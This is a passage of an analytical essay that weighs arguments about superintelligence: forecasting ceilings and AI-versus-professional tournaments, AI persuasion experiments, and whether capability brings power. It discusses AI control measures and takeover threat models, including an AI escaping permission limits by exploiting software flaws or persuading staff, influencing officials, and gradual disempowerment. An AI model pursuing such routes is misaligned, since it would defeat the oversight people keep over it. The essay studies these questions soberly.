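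However, "deciding what to build" includes both working out what customers need and choosing whose needs matter and whether the product is worth having. Working out what customers need is an ability like any other, and an AI might become better at it than any product manager. That wouldn't entitle it to make the choice. An architect may do all the structural calculations for a house and may even predict better than the client which kitchen the client will enjoy, but the client can still choose a different kitchen because it is their house.

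Genewein and colleagues have a similar reason for rejecting the human obsolescence definition. They argue that even if people could no longer add any intellectual work to a powerful system, producing things that people find worthwhile would still require people to use it. This seems right, but it isn't evidence that people are as intelligent as the system, since a client can have final approval of an engineer's plans without being a good engineer.

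Judging results usually requires ability. A computer can check a formal proof, but a reviewer needs medical knowledge to judge a treatment plan, and one who knows much less than the AI will often reject good plans. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, and automatic cut-offs that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because they expect that person to start approving decisions without checking them, or the system to lose out to less safe competitors.

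Human checks can also be worth having even when they lower the average score. Suppose an AI agent does 1,000 tasks for a company and fails only one, by deleting the customer database. A reviewer prevents the deletion but spoils 10 other tasks by objecting to good work. The success rate falls from 99.9% to 99%, so the reviewer's marginal contribution is negative by that measure, but the company would still be glad to have the reviewer.

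People still need to check the work of present AI systems. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case people could take over the rest. But if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, people have to check everything. This unreliability is a good reason to keep people involved now, but the reason would disappear if agents became reliable.

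Narayanan now describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone, and thinks people can win it. This improves on the essay's claim because it allows that people could lose. But Narayanan also wants policy to prevent AI systems from owning and running companies. Such a rule could keep people in charge without showing that people with AI run companies better than AI would alone.

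Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that AI companies should build systems specifically to do AI research with people. They expect this to be safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself. Nobody would need to make this partnership a research goal if people with AI were bound to stay ahead of AI alone.

The strong version of the argument from tools fails. An AI can usefully be called more intelligent than the people who use it if it does better without their help. Chess programs already do, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account. Their comparison therefore gives "superintelligence" a fairly precise meaning, as a system that, in virtually every domain, would do no better with help from even well-trained people. No current system comes close to that across so many domains.

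A weaker version of the claim holds. Tools, including AI, greatly extend what people can do, and people can still set goals for a system whose work they can't improve. They can also keep the right to reject its results, but they will use that right well only if they find reliable ways to judge work beyond their own abilities.

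## Whether human performance is already near the limit: forecasting, persuasion and mathematics

An AI can outperform people with good tools only if the task leaves those people room to improve. Chess left plenty of room, but Narayanan and Kapoor think most real work leaves much less, so even a far more capable system would perform about as well as a trained human team. Evidence could refute this claim, but not their objections to the word "superintelligence".

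### Three kinds of limit

In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and knowledge limits (as in medical research).

Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". A chess player can see the whole board and knows all the rules, but can't examine enough moves, and more computing power helps directly with this limit. A medical researcher lacks facts that nobody has yet, such as whether a new drug damages the liver, and thinking harder about the old facts only helps so far. Writing presumably has an intrinsic limit, since a cleverer writer can't make a set of instructions a thousand times better once it is clear and complete.

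It isn't always obvious whether the limit on a task is human or irreducible. Biologists used to need long laboratory work to find a protein's shape, so the obstacle looked like a lack of knowledge. AlphaFold then worked out most shapes from data that biologists already had. *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses this case to argue that the limit had been a human one.

People are also much further from the limit on some tasks than on others. According to a calculation on the blog Second Thoughts, a smartphone can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers with the energy in about 0.00003 grams of fat, while a person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes. In the blog's view, people are much less bad at chess than at multiplication.

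In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think people are already close to the limit at two tasks. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. They reason that both tasks have a high irreducible error, which no one can avoid because the outcome is partly random.

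### The lowest possible error

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes this idea precise. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't do anything about p(1 − p). The other part is the squared distance between the forecast and p. If p is 0.7, the scores are:

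| Forecast | Unavoidable error | Avoidable error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores only 0.04 worse than a perfect forecaster, so on questions like this a superintelligence could not score much better than a competent amateur.

But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the public polls give a candidate a 70% chance, and a private poll would change this to either 90% or 50%, with equal probability. Someone who has seen the private poll can expect a score of 0.09 in one case and 0.25 in the other, for an average of 0.17. The floor has dropped from 0.21 to 0.17, although the election is the same. The floor would be zero for someone who knew how everyone would vote.

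This is why we can't work out the floor from human scores. Suppose the best forecasters average 0.21 over hundreds of such elections. They may have reached the floor, or the public polls may contain an unnoticed pattern that separates the 90% candidates from the 50% ones, which would put the floor at 0.17. In both cases the forecasters would get the same scores, and the candidates they rated at 70% would win 70% of the time. We would learn about the pattern only when someone used it to score better. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly doubts that we can tell how random the world is "from our position of lesser understanding".

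### Why put the limit at the human level?

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level, citing the field's history. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring forecasting skill around 1985 and later identified "superforecasters", who did better than anyone before them. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. The AI Futures Project suggests that someone looking for the limit would have picked professional pundits in 1980 and individual superforecasters in 2010. It compares this reasoning to concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles per hour because the fastest human runs at that speed.

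Superforecasters were more accurate than pundits who could read much the same news, so the pundits' errors can't have been close to as small as that information allowed. But this doesn't show how much further forecasting can improve. The remaining gains may be small, as in sprinting, where athletes still break records but only by hundredths of a second.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant that irreducible error is fixed. Better polling lowers it, and better training helps people use the polls. But they think forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so an expert team with simple tools can get nearly all the useful information out of the available data. They contrast this with chess, where huge amounts of computation give AI a decisive advantage.

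They are therefore claiming that good teams will stay close to the floor even as it moves. This is consistent, but their reason for it is doubtful, because forecasting can use an enormous amount of reading even if it doesn't need much calculation. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take a human forecaster a week. An AI agent from Preseen, a forecasting company that de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A human team could have done the same, but hardly any team would learn Amharic to answer one question. Speed may therefore matter in forecasting after all.

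### Bots against professionals

The best evidence comes from tournaments in which Metaculus compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then combined the professionals' forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

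On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the outcome 41% where the professionals gave it 50%. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
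| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, because a p-value that high for an average gap of only 0.26 implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Either team could still be several points better than the other.

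 The summer result is therefore compatible with a modest lead for either side, and it is less precise than the one from spring.

The professionals still do better individually. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. But a simpler bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions, according to *ai forecasting in 2026*.

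The tournaments are a fairly close test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, although they use the median of ten forecasts rather than the answer of a team that has debated the question, and they cover business and sport as well as geopolitics. The prediction has held so far, because the bots haven't outperformed the professionals, but the gap between them nearly closed in under a year.

The other main test is ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI is Not Normal Technology* had cited the institute's earlier projection that AI would reach parity by mid-2027. AI had already matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from data series such as share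 prices. In July, Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. These questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams.

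Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market. The institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *the copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the prices they saw, and that none demonstrably did better. A program that copied prices set by skilled people would match those people and then stop improving, which could look like a natural limit even if much better forecasts were possible.

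AI forecasters also seem weaker on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AIs from a year earlier did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

### A ceiling or a crossing

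If AI and people are now about equally good at forecasting, both may have reached the same limit, or AI may be overtaking people as it continues to improve. Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) gives about a 70% chance that AI will keep improving well past the best humans.

Alexander discusses a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, who thinks the ceiling is close. The study found that prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models in forecasting sports results, and 6% less in forecasting film revenues. If markets full of motivated people improve so little on simple models, there may not be much left to gain. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by using salary caps to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than the 0.25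 earned by always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where many questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters do 0.13 better than that baseline. This leaves them with a score of about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that remaining error could be eliminated.

Alexander also roughly estimates how well the best possible AI might do. Suppose strong human forecasters have set a market's price at 50%, and the event later happens. The AI would have given it a 54% chance on average if its advantage over people were as large as the markets' advantage over simple models, and 62% if its advantage were as large as the gap between the best human chess players and perfect play. Alexander would find even four points exciting, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably deny that four points is a meaningful lead. Their prediction doesn't specify how large a lead would count.

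The clearest evidence against a ceiling at the human level would be a bot team that repeatedly beat a human team with good tools on new questions. If results vary as much from question to question as they did in spring, it would take about 50 questions to distinguish a five-point lead from chance, and more than 1,200 for a one-point lead. If new models kept improving at other tasks but stopped improving at forecasting once they reached the human level, that would be evidence for a ceiling, though researchers would also have to check that the models weren't just copying people.

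A quicker test is to average the two teams' forecasts. If both teams have the same information and have reached the floor, they must give the same probabilities. If one says 60% and the other 80%, at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the true probability is, the expected Brier score of the average forecast, 70%, is 0.01 better than the mean of the two teams' expected scores. So if two equally good teams often disagree by that much, averaging their forecasts will produce better forecasts than either team's, and people can't have been at the limit.

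Agreement between AI and human forecasts is harder to interpret. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two AI systems how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. All three may be close to the best possible forecast, or they may share a mistake.

Forecasts of AI progress suggest that forecasters do make shared mistakes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November. A single surprise doesn't prove much, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But if forecasters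 are wrong in the same direction year after year, some of their error is reducible, because they could adjust for it.

Researchers could measure the floor directly in an artificial world. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study forecasts about causes, because researchers can reload a saved game and replay it as often as they like. If a city falls in 700 out of 1,000 replays, its chance of falling was about 70%, and researchers can compare each forecast with that figure. The real world is more complicated than Freeciv, but the game could show whether experienced people get close to the limit in a world they know well.

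### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because a proper test needs trained human persuaders and has to measure whether people act against their own interest, not just whether they change their minds.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that experiments are already refuting the prediction. It cites a 2025 study in which Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater about 64% of the time, excluding ties. But the human debaters had no special training, and changing one's mind about a political question isn't usually against one's interest.

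Another 2025 experiment, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, comes closer. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude succeeded more often than the human persuaders in both cases, including when the answers it argued for cost people money. However, the human persuaders weren't trained either, the sums were small, and the quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their interest. Tricking someone about a fact is probably easier than persuading them to do something they know will hurt them.

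Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2025, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, although the more persuasive models also made more false claims. Models without this training were therefore not at the limit of persuasion. But the study mainly compared AI systems with each other, so it doesn't show how far trained people are from that limit.

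*AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. These cases are a serious reason for concern, but they can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator, because they include no human comparison.

The evidence suggests that AI is already more persuasive than untrained people in some settings. Researchers don't yet know whether it can outperform experienced salespeople, negotiators or fraudsters. They could find out by having AI and these professionals each try, over several days, to talk people into giving up small amounts of money, using participants who had agreed beforehand to be deceived. Even if the AI only equalled the professionals in each conversation, it could hold millions of conversations at once.

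### Mathematics and the number of tasks like chess

Mathematics has no irreducible error of the kind that limits election forecasts. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on chance, and a mathematician doesn't have to wait for new data. By Narayanan's classification, the limits on finding a proof are mostly computational, although mathematicians usually think that finding one depends on having the right idea rather than calculating for longer.

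In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of problems the models hadn't seen before, and fell short of top mathematicians. Five months later, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

Mathematicians failed to find the proof for more than 160 years, and nobody could have told from those failures whether it was just out of reach or far beyond them. A long period without success, like a stable average score in forecasting, isn't evidence that people have reached a limit. The proof shows that a lot of room for progress remained in a subject where very able people had worked hard for a long time. It doesn't show how far AI is ahead of mathematicians, since a mathematician helped to find it.

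This doesn't refute the prediction about forecasting. Mathematics resembles chess in ways that forecasting doesn't, as a rough comparison shows:

| Task | Is the necessary information available? | Does chance affect the result? | How can someone check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | No | By playing the game |
| Mathematical proof | Yes | No | By computer, if the proof is formal |
| Programming to a precise specification | Mostly | Rarely | Often by computer |
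| Writing | Mostly | Little | By asking readers, who may disagree |
| Forecasting elections | Partly | Yes | By waiting for the result |
| Persuasion | Partly | Yes | By seeing what people do |
| Medical research | Often not | Yes | By slow and expensive trials |

Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that most tasks aren't like chess, but games are clearly not the only ones that are. A system that can find proofs can also help verify software or design computer chips, where a computer can check much of the work. The share of tasks that are like chess depends on whether we measure by kinds of task, hours of work or economic value, and nobody has reliable figures for any of these.

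Most jobs also combine different kinds of tasks. A medical researcher has to choose a molecule, design a trial, recruit patients and interpret the results. Choosing the molecule could become much more like chess if better data and simulations let a computer test candidates quickly, but recruiting patients probably couldn't.

People can sometimes change which group a task belongs to. Biologists spent decades collecting the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from, and mathematicians built the software that checks formal proofs. Both efforts gave AI systems many problems whose answers a computer could check. Forecasters can also collect the results of past elections, but the number of elections is limited, and nobody can rerun one to find out how likely its result was.

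## Whether greater capability brings greater power

An AI that far outperforms people at some task may still be unable to do much with the results. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor care less about a system's intelligence than about its power to modify its environment.

A person can be very capable but have little power, like a brilliant chemist in prison, or have a lot of power but little capability, like a careless night watchman with the keys to a chemical plant.

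The external limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on include the access people give a system, the law, and the institutions it must work through. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They blame institutions that are hard to reform, and a cleverer engineer wouldn't remove that obstacle.

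They also point out that a reader can accept either their economic argument (that people will adopt AI slowly) or their safety argument (that people can keep AI under control) without the other. For instance, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would give little protection against a dangerous system inside an AI company.

### Two causal chains

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two accounts of how people might lose control of AI. In both, greater capability leads to greater power, which leads to loss of control, but the accounts differ on which of these steps people can prevent.

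People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop an arbitrarily capable system from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on alignment, giving the system goals that fit human interests so that it won't use its power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by preventing capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Besides monitoring and automatic cut-offs, they recommend "least privilege", giving a system only the access its task requires. In the guide, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

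Suppose a company uses AI to run its payroll. The system can pay the employees on a list, but it can't add names or raise salaries. A much more intelligent system with the same permissions could steal no more than a simple one, unless it found a flaw in the software or talked someone into changing its permissions. Finding flaws and persuading people are both capabilities, so how well external limits hold depends partly on how capable the system is. Tight limits also make a system less useful. A company that wanted AI to run the whole business would have to give it far more access than payroll requires.

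### The argument from capability to power

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. The system is far more capable than people at the tasks that matter for gaining power.
2. It can turn this capability into resources or influence without permission.
3. Others can't match it with AI of their own.

So the system gains power.

This argument is about what the system could do, not what its goals would be, and it leaves open what happens to people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether people would then lose theirs. The answer depends on the kind of power, because a new trading partner can become rich without making anyone else poorer, but only one side can win an election or a war.

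### Long plans in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt it would be much better than people at long-term strategy, such as leading a company or a country, because the world is too chaotic for elaborate plans to work.

Weather forecasting shows why extra skill would bring diminishing returns. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would keep forecasts equally good for only about 20 days longer, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Barak and Edelman think business and politics are similar, and conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

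They also expect long-term strategy to be hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of plans with 100 steps will avoid one, but only about 1 in 23,000 plans with 1,000 steps will. A system that almost never succeeds gets almost no feedback about what works. This objection has weakened since they wrote the essay, when trial-and-error training had achieved little outside games. AI systems can now complete much longer software tasks, although programmers can test code and start again, which isn't possible with a country.

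One reader replied that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that beats people, whereas Barak and Edelman's argument requires every such strategy to fail. An AI may not even need a long-term strategy. If slightly better monthly decisions make a firm grow 1% a month faster than its rival, its size relative to the rival's will more than triple in ten years, even if it never plans more than a month ahead. Unpredictability therefore limits long plans much more than steady advantages. The rival could close the gap, though, if equally good AI helped with its monthly decisions.

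### Trust and authority

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out to Patel that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel agreed that the definition equated intelligence with power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since "the physicists are not running the world."

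Power depends on position as well as ability, so the definition can survive this objection if we compare people in the same position. Legg and Hutter's measure does this by putting every agent in the same environments. If Trump and a physicist both started as junior clerks in the same office, we could see who achieved more without counting the presidency in Trump's favour.

Patel thinks position matters most for power. Powerful people have the authority and trust to get many others to work with them, and Trump can do this because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate. Intelligence may do more for societies than for the people who have it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain's many inventors helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary capitalist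 ways, not a single AI to outthink everyone.

Evidence about people fits this view fairly well. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above average but earned a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

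But a job that requires intelligence, ambition, charm and luck will usually go to someone who has a fair amount of each, not to the most intelligent candidate. The Swedish results are compatible with this. Executives of the smallest companies in the data scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, lower than those who ran larger companies. One of Patel's readers made a similar point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

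These comparisons also involve only people, and a superintelligence would be much further above us than any person is. AI Impacts replies that people already differ a lot. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random may be 400 to 2,800 points. But chess is only one game, and nobody is as far ahead of other people at everything as the best players are at chess, so we have no human example of how much power such a lead would bring.

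The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, argues that a lack of intelligence doesn't hold back economic growth. After an engineer at an AI company suggested that AI could bring clean water to poor cities, Fukuyama replied that we already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unions want to protect jobs, shopkeepers don't want anyone to dig up their streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but couldn't overcome them.

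This is a strong argument against expecting AI to transform poor cities quickly. It is a weaker argument that AI couldn't gain power, because the water mafias gained power without legitimate authority. Seizing part of a water system or blocking a new one requires far fewer people than the thousands who must cooperate to build one. Some AI could therefore have dangerous power even if AI did little for economic growth.

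### Permission that people already give

The AI Futures Project replies that AI won't have to overcome much resistance, because people will give it access. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy software that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can just ask ChatGPT about a patient. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads.

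In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using their own models and face little regulation when they do. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The project suggests that a superintelligence inside an AI company could help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

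These figures show that people adopt AI quickly, but a doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment still decides what to prescribe. Patients have given ChatGPT no authority, and the doctor can stop using it at any time. An AI would gain power from this kind of use only if people let it make the decisions, or came to depend on it so much that they couldn't go back to making them themselves.

In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, more general and especially more autonomous, it will give its users less and less power and absorb more and more. Suppose a company lets an AI system draft its orders for parts. Later the system places the orders itself, and a few years after that nobody in the company knows the suppliers. The managers could still switch the system off, but doing so would stop production.

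Aguirre accepts that people might in theory keep control of a superintelligence by using formally verified systems (software with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified) and increasing their capability gradually. He thinks companies would have to reverse almost everything about their current approach to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor also list formal verification as a method of control, so they and Aguirre disagree mainly about how hard control is and whether companies will make the effort.

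AI can also bring power to its owners without gaining any for itself. AI Impacts notes that AI systems probably won't receive wages, so the money they earn will go to their owners. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. On this view, a perfectly obedient system with no power of its own could still be catastrophic if its owner used it to make weapons.

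### Humans and other animals

Human dominance over other animals seems to show that greater capability can bring power without permission. Chimpanzees never agreed to let humans decide which forests to cut down. If Bostrom is right that humans dominate because of their brains, a machine that surpassed us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees might dominate us in the same way.

AI Impacts objects that individual intelligence explains little of people's power. It compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge other people accumulated and from institutions that help millions of strangers cooperate. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he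 was cleverer. They think humans' ability to pass on knowledge matters more than the difference in individual intelligence between a human and a chimpanzee.

Like the argument from tools, these examples compare people only with other people, so they don't show that brains are unimportant to the difference between people and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't learn to read. The most likely explanation is that human brains made it possible to accumulate knowledge, which then produced most of humanity's power.

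If so, AI's prospects depend partly on whether it can use human culture as well as people do. It has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with each other, which would leave them at least as likely to outperform us. But people also learn by copying habits, and they benefit from factories built on knowledge that nobody has fully written down. They also have legal rights, jobs and relationships that societies may not grant to AI.

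The importance of culture also affects how much we should expect from a single system. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians, working on it. AI Impacts concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be expected to produce better weapons than a whole society can. This is a good objection to the idea of a sudden takeover by one moderately superhuman system. It applies much less to a superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues' sense, which would outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, or to millions of cooperating copies. AI Impacts thinks that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over.

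Other species provide little support for a general link between intelligence and control. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they don't rule them. Humans never had to escape from chimpanzees' control, whereas AI systems run on computers that people own, and people can study these systems, limit their access and switch them off. Human history therefore shows that a large enough advantage can bring dominance, but not that a system could come to dominate the species that initially controls it.

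### Rivals with AI of their own

People who faced a very capable AI would probably have AI too. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term goals and people helped by "short-term AI", which does work that others can judge as soon as it is finished, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. Since they expect AI to have little advantage at long-term strategy, they don't think the first firm would have an overwhelming lead. People could also use short-term AI to prove that important software is secure, which would protect it against both AI and human attackers.

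AI Impacts adds that being able to do something yourself, rather than with a tool, often matters less than it seems. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may find more bargains in the supermarket, but anyone choosing a mortgage can take the time to use a calculator. An AI that acts for itself would therefore have its biggest advantage over people with tools in fast exchanges, such as a cyberattack or a fast-changing battle, and a smaller one in slow, important work, such as a major scientific project. Employers may also prefer people with tools to an equally good AI agent whose aims they can't check.

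However, rivals must have their AI in time. If the amount of useful research an AI company's systems could do doubled every month, a competitor three months behind would face systems that could do eight times as much as its own. Rivals also need AI that is on their side. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a fault that makes one system dangerous may also affect the systems meant to stop it. One of AI Impacts' readers also pointed out that once AI is better than people, two AIs working together should beat a person working with an AI.

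AI Impacts tests the whole argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Large corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do things no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to destroy humanity. A corporation's employees can refuse orders or report crimes, and governments and other corporations can oppose it. An AI that needed no employees would face only outside opposition, so the third premise is especially important for AI.

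Even if rivals could match each other's AI and so prevent any one of them from dominating, people in general might still lose power. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that small increases in AI capability could eventually disempower humanity without any AI systems working together to seize power. Suppose ten competing banks each let AI make more of their decisions because the others are doing so. No bank gains an advantage and no AI defeats another, but after twenty years people make hardly any of the decisions at any of the banks.

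### Two senses of "intelligence"

A powerful AI must also have goals that conflict with human interests to be dangerous on its own account. Many writers support the claim that it could have such goals with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal might then be to make as many paperclips as possible.

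In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses, a mistake called equivocation. They think the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and perhaps change them, as people do.

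Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that only plays Go is like the soldier. To threaten humanity, it would have to think about more than the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can think this broadly would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

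In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The system could consider other goals, but its only standard for choosing between them would be its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would usually keep its goal. Similarly, a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed all concern for their children. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy paperclips unless the maximiser adopts a different goal.

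Häggström seems right that the argument can avoid equivocation, because a system can be very good at achieving its goals in the whole world, not just in a board game, without caring about ethics. Con artists understand their victims' feelings well and exploit them anyway. But as Müller and Cannon point out, the argument does assume that understanding what is right wouldn't by itself make the system want to do it. Häggström leaves some questions open in case moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) is correct. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

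The three premises about power don't rely on the orthogonality thesis. If Müller and Cannon are right, a superintelligence might be less likely to misuse its power, but it wouldn't necessarily have less of it.

### A brilliant adviser and a mediocre system

Two cases test how far an AI's power can diverge from its capability. In one, a brilliant AI advises a mayor but can't spend money, control machines or contact anyone else. In the other, a mediocre AI has extensive access.

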